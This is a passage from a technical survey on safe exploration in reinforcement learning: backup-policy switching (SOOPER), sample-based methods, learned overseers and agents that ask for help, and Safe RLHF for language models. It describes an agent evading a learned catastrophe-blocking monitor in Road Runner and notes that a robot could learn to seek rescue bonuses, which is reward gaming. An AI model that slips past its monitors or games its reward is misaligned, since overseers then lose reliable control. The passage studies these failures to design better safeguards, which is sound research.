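Three methods from 2021 used a similar idea with neural networks. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a task policy and a recovery policy for getting out of danger. It also uses earlier data that include violations to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action is too high, the recovery policy takes over.

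Bharadhwaj and colleagues developed conservative safety critics, which deliberately overestimate the probability of failure so that an unfamiliar action is less likely to look safe merely because the critic has no data on it. Whenever the critic rejects an action, the agent samples another.

SAILR, by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, intervenes when a proposed action is too much riskier than letting a backup policy act instead. During training, an intervention ends the run with a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid triggering one. Wendl and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The designer has to choose the penalty, and SAILR's performance guarantee relies on interventions becoming rare, with no indication of when that will happen.

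### SOOPER's rule for handing over control

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the backup policy as both a safety net and a source of guidance. At every step t, it adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and then hands over to the backup policy. The learner may act only if

(c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(t−1) c_(t−1)) + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d.

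Otherwise the backup policy acts. Here d is the budget and Q is the pessimistic estimate. The table shows how this might work for the cart, with a budget of 0.2 and no discounting. The cart has lightly scraped a wall before reaching the doorway.

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost of action and handover | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Learner |
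| Doorway | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 | Learner |
| Busy waiting room | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | Backup policy |
| Same room, after more data | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | Learner |

The rule lets the learner act only if doing so leaves enough of the budget for the backup policy to finish the run. If the next proposal fails the check, the backup policy can take over without exceeding the budget on average. The learner can therefore go to places the backup policy would avoid, as long as it can still hand over control in time.

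The uncertainty penalty makes the estimate pessimistic. Ideally, SOOPER would find the world model that gives the highest cost among all those consistent with its data, but the search is intractable. It uses its average model instead and adds

λ × (the model's uncertainty about the next state)

to the cost of every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that, for a large enough λ, the result is at least as high as the worst-case cost. The λ in their proof is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, so the theoretical penalty can be severe. In their practical version, the uncertainty is the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks. When they varied λ on a task of swinging up a pole, larger values kept the cost within the limit more consistently, while smaller ones earned more reward.

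### Learning to do without the backup policy

The learner trains on imagined runs in the world model, where it can safely try dangerous behaviour. An imagined run ends as soon as the switching rule would call the backup policy. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from then on.

Suppose the backup policy could earn at least 6 from the entrance to the waiting room, and the learner can earn 8 by a route that avoids a handover. Training favours that route. If the learner could earn only 5 on its own, it would do better to let the backup policy take over. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for handovers, and the algorithm can use ordinary reinforcement learning without a Lagrange multiplier.

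SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The data from these visits help the agent find better routes. They also reduce the uncertainty penalty, so the switching rule allows more behaviour on later runs.

Experiments support ending the imagined runs at a handover. When the runs continued past it, agents on two tasks kept incurring high costs, because nothing in training discouraged them from calling the backup policy. Ending the runs there made the number of handovers fall as training progressed. In another variant, Wendl and colleagues kept the handover rule but trained the learner with CRPO, which switches between reducing cost and increasing reward. This variant was safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward.

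### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove one theorem about safety and another about reward. Both assume that:

- random disturbances to the system are Gaussian and simply add to its next state;
- the system's dynamics, reward and cost change gradually, at rates no higher than known limits;
- the dynamics satisfy a known bound on their complexity, and the world model's confidence intervals contain the truth;
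- the backup policy stays within budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within budget in every training episode.

The theorem about reward covers the whole of training too. Over N episodes, the agent's regret is at most on the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from its data. If Γ grows slowly, the average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero. The exponent makes this a demanding condition, since Γ has to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N. Many earlier guarantees covered only the final policy, because the agent first explored without regard to reward and might perform very badly during that phase.

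### SOOPER on simulated robots and a real race car

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies with altered physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then continued learning with the true physics. To make the backup policies cautious, they varied the physics during training and raised the cost wherever the resulting predictions disagreed. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks. They compared it with SAILR, CRPO and an ordinary multiplier method, and its reward matched or exceeded that of each one that also stayed within the limit. The costs were averaged over batches of 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

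In the real-world test, a remote-controlled race car received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. Wendl and colleagues trained the backup policy in a physics simulator and ran the experiment with five random seeds. By the end of training, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the backup policy, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout. SOOPER also improved safely when the backup policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving instead of in the simulator.

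The experiment scored collisions with tyres by the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for little. This is good evidence that SOOPER can limit damage to equipment while learning on real hardware, but a hospital can't treat a gentle collision with a patient as minor.

The quality of the backup policy affected learning as well as safety. In one simulated task, the researchers reduced the target's radius from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger target as its backup, while SAILR used a hand-written rule that braked the robot. Both stayed safe, but SOOPER learned faster. Agents that trained their task policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a backup policy to keep them safe. For the cart, a policy that already delivers parcels slowly would therefore be a better backup than an emergency brake.

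### Testing a policy against many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published a different approach in May 2026, called SBSRL. It draws M sample models of how the world might work and looks for a policy that stays within budget in every one:

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M.

The margin Δ allows for the difference between the true world and the closest sample. SBSRL doesn't need an uncertainty penalty, which can be overcautious, but it has no backup policy to take over during a run.

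It also requires each policy to visit states with at least a certain amount of total uncertainty, instead of adding an exploration bonus to the reward. This requirement changes nothing if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration stops.

Vignola and colleagues prove that every policy is safe with high probability and that the final one is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. SBSRL can therefore get stuck for the same reason as SafeOpt.

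The theorem may require an enormous number of samples. Each sample is close enough to the true world with probability at least

p = exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)),

where D is the number of state variables, B bounds how far the true dynamics differ from the designers' initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. To have a 95% chance of at least one good match, the designers need about 3/p samples. With B = 2 and φ = 3, that is about 66,000 samples for two state variables and nearly 5 quadrillion for seven.

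The experiments used far fewer samples. With 30, SBSRL stayed within the limit on two simple simulated tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. The main runs used a faster sampling method that the theory doesn't cover, but a version closer to the theory also had no violations. For harder tasks, Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks, which their theorems don't cover. They tested it on the same kind of race car for 75 episodes, with three random seeds. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the average prediction had higher costs.

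The simulations compared the neural version of SBSRL with SOOPER, giving both the same initial data. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on all five tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Wendl is an author of both papers, so careless tuning is a less likely explanation for SOOPER's worse results. Still, the hospital may prefer SOOPER because it can hand over control in the middle of a run.

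### How the assumptions can fail

All these guarantees depend on confidence intervals that contain the truth. In the version of SafeOpt by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the correct width is

√β = B + 4s√(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the noise level and B is a bound on how complex the unknown safety function is. Nobody can read B off a sensor, so many users simply choose β by hand. The Mars experiment, for example, used β = 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that such shortcuts remove the guarantee and can lead to actual violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that methods of this type can't currently ensure safety in practice while they rely on a known B.

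One remedy is to estimate B from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses a deliberately high estimate and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. A Lipschitz constant could be used instead of B, but the paper notes that it is similarly hard to estimate. The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL assume that B is known. Their neural versions replace the intervals with disagreement among networks, which doesn't reveal mistakes that all the networks share.

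The backup policy is just as hard to verify. Even if staff used all 400 answers to judge its runs and found none unsafe, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe runs would be about 0.75%, or 150 in 20,000 runs. The hospital would need other evidence, such as years of records from a similar cart.

Most of these methods also assume that someone resets the agent after each run, and Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without resets to future work. An earlier method, MASE, assumes that an emergency stop is available in every state. A cart comes closer to meeting this assumption than an aircraft does, but it still needs room to brake.

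The hospital's biggest practical problem is that SOOPER's switching rule needs the cost of every step. Sensors can measure the cost of scuffs and contacts, but staff can give only one answer per 10,000 steps about whether the cart is crowding patients. Wendl and colleagues show that SOOPER can use a learned cost if it adds a margin for uncertainty, but in their experiments the model learned from costs recorded at every step. With so few staff answers, the margin could easily use up the budget. An uncertainty of only 0.001 per step adds up to 0.2 over 200 steps, which is the whole budget in the example above, so the cart would hand over control immediately. A smaller margin would allow more exploration, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

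A more realistic plan is to use SOOPER for the costs that sensors can measure and have staff approve new routes and manoeuvres before the cart tries them.

### Is preventing accidents the right goal?

Researchers disagree about whether "safe exploration" should mean preventing accidents during training. This definition works well for self-driving cars, because engineers know that a collision is bad and can use that knowledge to guide training. Some researchers think it makes little sense for very capable AI systems, because under it an engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake. If a system can act in ways its engineers don't foresee, they can't list all its possible accidents in advance or supply a backup policy that avoids them.

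Others doubt that "accidental mistake" is a meaningful category, because it has several conflicting definitions. They describe current research as an attempt to reduce the harm an agent does when it tries different policies across training episodes. On this view, a cost limit is part of the goal the designers have set, and constrained optimisation is mostly a way of specifying that goal. If an agent learns for itself how to explore, it becomes even less clear which mistakes are accidental, because the agent has to weigh exploration against its other goals.

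For the cart, both sides would count hitting a patient as a failure, and the methods in this section would help prevent it. The disagreement matters more when an agent correctly predicts what its action will do. Suppose the cart predicts that a shortcut will frighten patients, but its cost model leaves out fright. Taking the shortcut is then not an exploration mistake, and better confidence intervals would not prevent it. SOOPER's switching rule would allow the shortcut because it adds nothing to the predicted cost.

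## Human intervention and agents that ask for help

A person watching the cart can stop it for reasons that nobody put into a cost model, such as a patient looking frightened. But the hospital can't afford to have someone watch all 4 million steps. Researchers have tried to save the overseer's time by training a program to imitate the overseer or by letting the agent decide when to call for help.

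### Replacing the overseer with a classifier

Saunders and colleagues tested the first approach in 2017 on three Atari games. A human overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the overseer's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. Its threshold for blocking was low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions.

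Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the experiments used stand-ins for catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, which wouldn't work for a cart that is already going too fast to stop.

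Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those with it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A hospital facing a danger this simple could probably keep its Blocker if it changed the learning algorithm.

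Road Runner was harder. A player who dies at the right moment on the first level gets to repeat part of it, which earns more points than a beginner can get on the second level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

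Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, or one death every 10,000 frames. This was 50 times lower than the rate of 0.005 without oversight. Before the correction, random exploration had led the agent to behaviour that the Blocker failed to stop, and the reward then reinforced it. The same could happen with any learned classifier that blocks rewarded actions.

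### Why the penalty-only agent never became safe

Saunders and colleagues also trained comparison agents that still received the penalty but were no longer blocked once the overseer had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than an agent could earn in a game. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe, since each attempt would have succeeded without the Blocker. They compared agents that were still learning with agents whose policy they had frozen by setting the learning rate to zero. They also compared agents that chose actions partly at random with agents that always chose the most probable action. The table shows attempted catastrophes per game.

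| | Partly random actions | Most probable action only |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning rate set to zero | 0.003 | 0 |

Freezing the policy helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. This points to forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had described in deep Q-networks. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. To switch off its Blocker after training, a hospital would at least have to stop the cart from learning further.

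### The cost of watching

By the labour formula given earlier, collecting the Pong Blocker's examples took about four hours, but would have taken 110 days with an agent that already avoided the danger. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

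Suppose the cart's Blocker needs 120 examples of an imminent collision, each run takes a minute to watch, and the staff have about seven hours available. The untrained cart would produce one example per 100 runs, so someone would have to watch 12,000 runs, which would take 200 hours. At one example per 10,000 runs, it would take 20,000 hours.

One remedy that Saunders and colleagues suggest is to seek out catastrophes early, for instance with an agent trained in a simulator to cause them. Another is to let the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory. The program that calls the overseer back must then catch every new kind of catastrophe, either by blocking the action itself or by making sure that a person is watching.

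### A theory of asking for help

Plaut and colleagues study when an agent can safely decide for itself whether to ask for help. At each step, the agent observes an input, such as the cart's sensor readings, and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action. It never sees the payoff, the probability that the step avoids catastrophe, because in practice people can observe only whether a catastrophe happened.

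The product of the payoffs described earlier is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

The agent also needs some basis for applying an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

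|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a for input x, m(x) is the mentor's action for x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. For example, if a porter slows down for a patient on crutches, slowing down should also be fairly safe for a patient with a walking frame.

Even with this assumption, safety is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

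Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 100,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky, most of all in the middle of the section. An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so an agent that asks 10,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 90% of sections.

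The agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 400,000, because local generalization limits how far the risk can rise within such a narrow section. But these risks accumulate, leaving the agent only about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over longer periods, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, in which case this chance falls to zero.

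### Following the best policy and asking about unfamiliar inputs

The proof needs a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without limit. A porter's rule is probably simpler, such as "stop if anyone is within a certain distance", which switches only once. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Depending on how they measure complexity, they may also need the inputs not to be too concentrated in a few places. Their algorithm then works as follows:

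1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random in proportion to the weights, so that policies with a good record usually win.
3. Find the most similar recorded input for which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor and record the answer.
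4. If it is similar enough, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Regret is at most roughly the number of mistakes times the risk of each. With a suitable similarity threshold, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe the input. For a million steps in one dimension, that comes to 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01, or one extra percentage point of risk. In ten dimensions, it comes to about 720,000 questions and a regret of about 0.5. Inputs in ten dimensions are rarely close together, so the agent has to ask about most of them.

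The cart's sensors produce far more than ten numbers. Even if they produced only one, the bound for 4 million steps would be about 317,000 questions, and the staff can answer 400. These bounds are for the worst case, and a real cart might need many fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 400 would be enough.

### When a mistake changes what comes next

In that theory, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. But the cart also has to make deliveries, and a wrong turn changes which situations it meets afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the theory to MDPs in which some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the difference in total reward between the agent and the mentor when each starts separately from the same state. If the agent's first action traps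 it in a worse place than the mentor would reach, that mistake can add to its regret at every later step.

The main result is that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Suppose the algorithm's total catastrophe regret over T steps is at most R. The paper treats each small chance of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone as a chance of catastrophe, so at any step the agent's distribution of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. If the reward at each step is at most 1, this difference reduces the agent's reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. The agent's own poor choices reduce it by at most another R, so the agent earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor.

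With the paper's own algorithm, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions. For a million steps in one dimension, this is about 32,000 questions and an average loss of 0.03 per step. In ten dimensions, it is about 534,000 questions and an average loss per step of more than half the maximum reward. The paper describes such rates as "only barely sublinear" and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It suggests starting from recorded data so that the agent doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. For example, a hospital could supply recordings of its porters.

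### Bayesian agents

An older line of work uses explicit beliefs about the world instead of similarity. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If not, it lets the advisor decide.

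The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, a state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve. The advisor must also take the best action with at least some small probability. Even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre, the agent will approach the best possible performance. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches the mentor's performance.

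Ignoring constants, planning about a million steps ahead contributes a factor of only around 30 to Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations. The bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 1,000 hypotheses multiply it by about 32,000, to roughly a million. The theorem also requires finitely many states, and the cart will rarely be in exactly the same state twice.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the limit on states and allows an infinite list of world models. The agent takes the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It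 defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case result is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes any event that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

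The proof uses an imaginary world model for each event E. It matches the real world until E happens, after which the reward is zero for ever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth, so with high probability it keeps some share of the agent's belief. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. If w is the model's initial probability, the agent respects the precedent with probability at least

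1 − (1 − β)/w.

With w = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the true model and its imaginary copies gain probability as other models fail.

The agent treats all new events alike, including harmless ones, so it would avoid using a new lift until a porter had taken it there. It can also be computed only with very simple sets of models, and there is no bound on how long it takes to catch up with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because of such problems, but they need a reliable measure of similarity instead.

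### Robots that ration human help

Robotics researchers have looked for rules that require less human effort. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, some methods have an expert label the states that the learner reached, some let the expert take control at will, and others let the robot request help. With ThriftyDAgger, a method of the last kind, the robot asks for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree or when it seems likely to fail at the task.

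*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that a robot's uncertainty can be a poor guide to when it needs help. In simulated driving, the robot's uncertainty stayed low when the car ahead suddenly turned right, although the human expert saw a need to intervene. At another point, the robot was uncertain about a bend that it could already handle.

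Their method, AIM, instead learns to predict when the expert would step in. It gives low scores to the expert's actions and high scores to robot actions that clearly differ from them. It also passes high scores back to earlier states, so the robot can ask for help before the trouble starts. An expert watches the first two runs, and after that the robot asks whenever its score is in roughly the top 5%.

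With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's final policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 84% for the expert and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. A method in which the expert watched constantly and decided when to take over reached 61%. But the expert was a neural network, which could always supply an action and did not tire. AIM's threshold would also trigger far too many questions for the cart. If 1 step in 20 prompted a question, the hospital's 400 answers would run out after 40 runs.

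*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a program on a real robot arm with human operators. When the program detects that the robot has made no progress for a while, it finds a similar failure in its memory and steers the arm towards a more promising state that the robot reached later in that earlier attempt. The operator has to step in only when this isn't enough. The table compares the program with HiL-SERL, the standard method it builds on, in which the operator makes all the corrections.

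| Task | Steps under human control: HiL-SERL | Steps under human control: UniIntervene | Success: HiL-SERL | Success: UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an aubergine | 28.7% | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 15.8% | 60% | 70% |
| Inserting a memory module | 32.3% | 12.1% | 85% | 95% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 10.9% | 85% | 90% |
| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 24.1% | 85% | 90% |
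| Average | 34.3% | 14.6% | 81% | 88% |

Human control fell by half or more on nearly every task. The gain in success is less certain, since each figure comes from only 20 test runs. The measure of human control also leaves out time the operator spends watching without touching the controls. A lack of progress is a poor sign of danger. It would reveal that a cart was stuck behind a trolley, but not that it was speeding towards a patient, because the cart would still be making progress.

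### How people actually intervene

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The supervisors controlled the robot for about 40,000 of 200,000 steps. They stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. Most simulated overseers instead react to a single bad action. AIM's simulated expert steps in as soon as its action and the robot's differ, so AIM's results may not carry over to real overseers.

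The corrections were also worse than the demonstrations people gave when they controlled the robot throughout, and in the same states the fully trained robot usually chose better actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try, by giving the robot a small bonus for the steps a person controlled. If they added this bonus to the reward in the usual way, it would also raise the value of whatever led to the takeover, and the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. They prevent this by keeping the bonus out of the estimates of future reward. Their method had success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

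The timing of interventions also matters. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator fully guide the first three to five runs, then let the robot explore within safety limits. The operator should step in early at a given spot only after the robot has gone badly wrong there twice. According to the paper, operators can't follow this procedure strictly. It is also suitable only when the robot can make the same mistake twice without causing unacceptable harm.

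### Overseers who are late, bored or wrong

Saunders and colleagues note that human intervention works only if events unfold slowly enough. At 2 metres per second, the cart needs 2 metres to stop, and it travels another 2 if the overseer takes a second to react. If a visitor steps out 3 metres ahead, the overseer can't prevent the collision. At 0.5 metres per second, the cart needs only about 0.6 metres, including the reaction time. Late reactions also affect the training data. In a one-minute run of 200 steps, a one-second delay puts the label about three steps too late, and a Blocker trained on such labels will tend to block too late.

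Overseers find it harder to stay attentive as the cart improves. At one near-collision per 10,000 one-minute runs, an overseer would wait an average of 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, before having to intervene. It is better for the cart to stop and ask. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a program could block any action that may lead somewhere new and send it to a person to judge later. A cart can usually wait for the answer, unless it has stopped where it blocks something important, such as a fire exit.

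The mentor can also make mistakes, which affect each guarantee differently. Plaut and colleagues bound regret relative to the mentor, so if porters injure 1 patient in 1,000 runs, the cart may do the same. Kosoy's proof fails if the advisor ever enters a trap. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, a porter's accident sets a precedent, so the guarantee no longer rules out a repeat.

Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. A porter who has never left a cart on a ramp may not notice that the cart is about to park on one. This is a reason to ask staff "what would you do here?" as well as "is this safe?".

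### When the agent doesn't know that it should ask

The most dangerous failure occurs when the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. The guarantees based on similarity assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

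Small differences can matter a great deal. In the paper's example, the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray is wider than 3 millimetres, but a detector that simply compared sizes would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as almost the same. To the cart, a wet floor may look nearly identical to a dry one, and a patient who is about to stand up may look like one who is resting. In such cases the cart will be wrongly confident and won't ask for help.

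Novelty detectors work better when a new situation looks different from familiar ones. In Road Runner, the corner where the agent waited to die looked unlike its usual positions, so a novelty detector might have alerted the overseer before the Blocker failed.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. To stay within 400 answers over 4 million steps, the cart can ask only once every 50 runs on average. A detector that raised a false alarm on 1 step in 1,000 would generate 4,000 questions. The hospital could set the threshold by staging unfamiliar scenes with dummies, spilled water and borrowed equipment, and counting how often the cart stops to ask. The hospital should put the dangers the cart misses into the shield or the cost model, because it can't rely on the cart to ask about them.

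## Applying these methods to language models and software agents

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that answers patients' questions and a software agent that does the cart's paperwork by reading ward requests, editing the delivery schedule, emailing suppliers and ordering linen. Both run on a language model, a neural network that writes text. The chatbot is easier to train safely than the cart, but the paperwork agent has many of the cart's problems.

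### What changes when the action is a piece of text

For a chatbot, the user's prompt is the state and the whole reply is usually the action. The task ends after one reply, so nobody has to work out which of 200 steps caused a failure. The designers can sample several replies to the same prompt and have people judge them before any patient reads one. A dangerous reply in training therefore does little harm, and the chatbot can learn from thousands of its own mistakes without a backup policy. However, people still have to read the worst replies, and Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, held regular in-person meetings for their labellers to reduce stress.

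Examples of dangerous behavior are also easier to collect. The hospital can't arrange a real near-collision, but researchers can write prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected 333,963 safety labels on replies to such prompts, 55% of them "unsafe". Such data is useful for training a cost model, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would do harm in ordinary use.

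The paperwork agent needs the protections that the chatbot can do without, because its actions take effect immediately. It can't recall an email or easily cancel a delivered order, and an early mistake changes the situations it faces later.

### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues were the first to combine a cost limit with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small model by today's standards, and repeated the following steps three times:

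1. The current model writes three to six replies to each prompt. From the second round on, researchers add prompts that got harmful replies out of the previous version.
2. Crowdworkers check each reply against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
3. They rank the replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about making a drug could come first in one ranking and last in the other.
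4. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, which set its zero point in the same way as in PbCRL.
5. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier holds the average cost under a limit. A penalty for straying far from the starting model discourages replies that merely exploit errors in the two learned models.

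The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d),

where J_c is a running average of recent costs. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. Because the rule works on the logarithm, λ can get very small but never reaches zero. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards, which left a margin for error.

On a set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier.

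Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately also made crowdworkers' answers more consistent. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the harmlessness comparisons, but on only 62% of the comparisons that covered both.

All this took far more feedback than the hospital has. For a sense of scale, BeaverTails, a sister project, contains 361,903 pairs of replies that people compared on both measures. It also has safety labels, which outnumber the cart's 400 answers by more than 800 to 1.

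### When very safe replies pay for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues wanted to keep every reply under the limit, but they settled for limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. An average is a weaker limit here than it was for wall scuffs because a learned cost can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though half its replies are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

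RePO replaces each reply's cost C with max(C, 0), so an extremely cautious reply cannot offset a harmful one. The penalty weight grows as long as any sampled reply is unsafe. One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit on average cost made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96% of RePO's replies safe, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF, and RePO's replies were also more helpful.

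Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the new model's replies by cost, do the same for the starting model, and compare the two lists position by position. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the new model's replies stay within, and Q₀(q) is the same for the starting model, they require

∫ w(q) max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

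The weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters most, and κ is the required improvement, which they set to 10.

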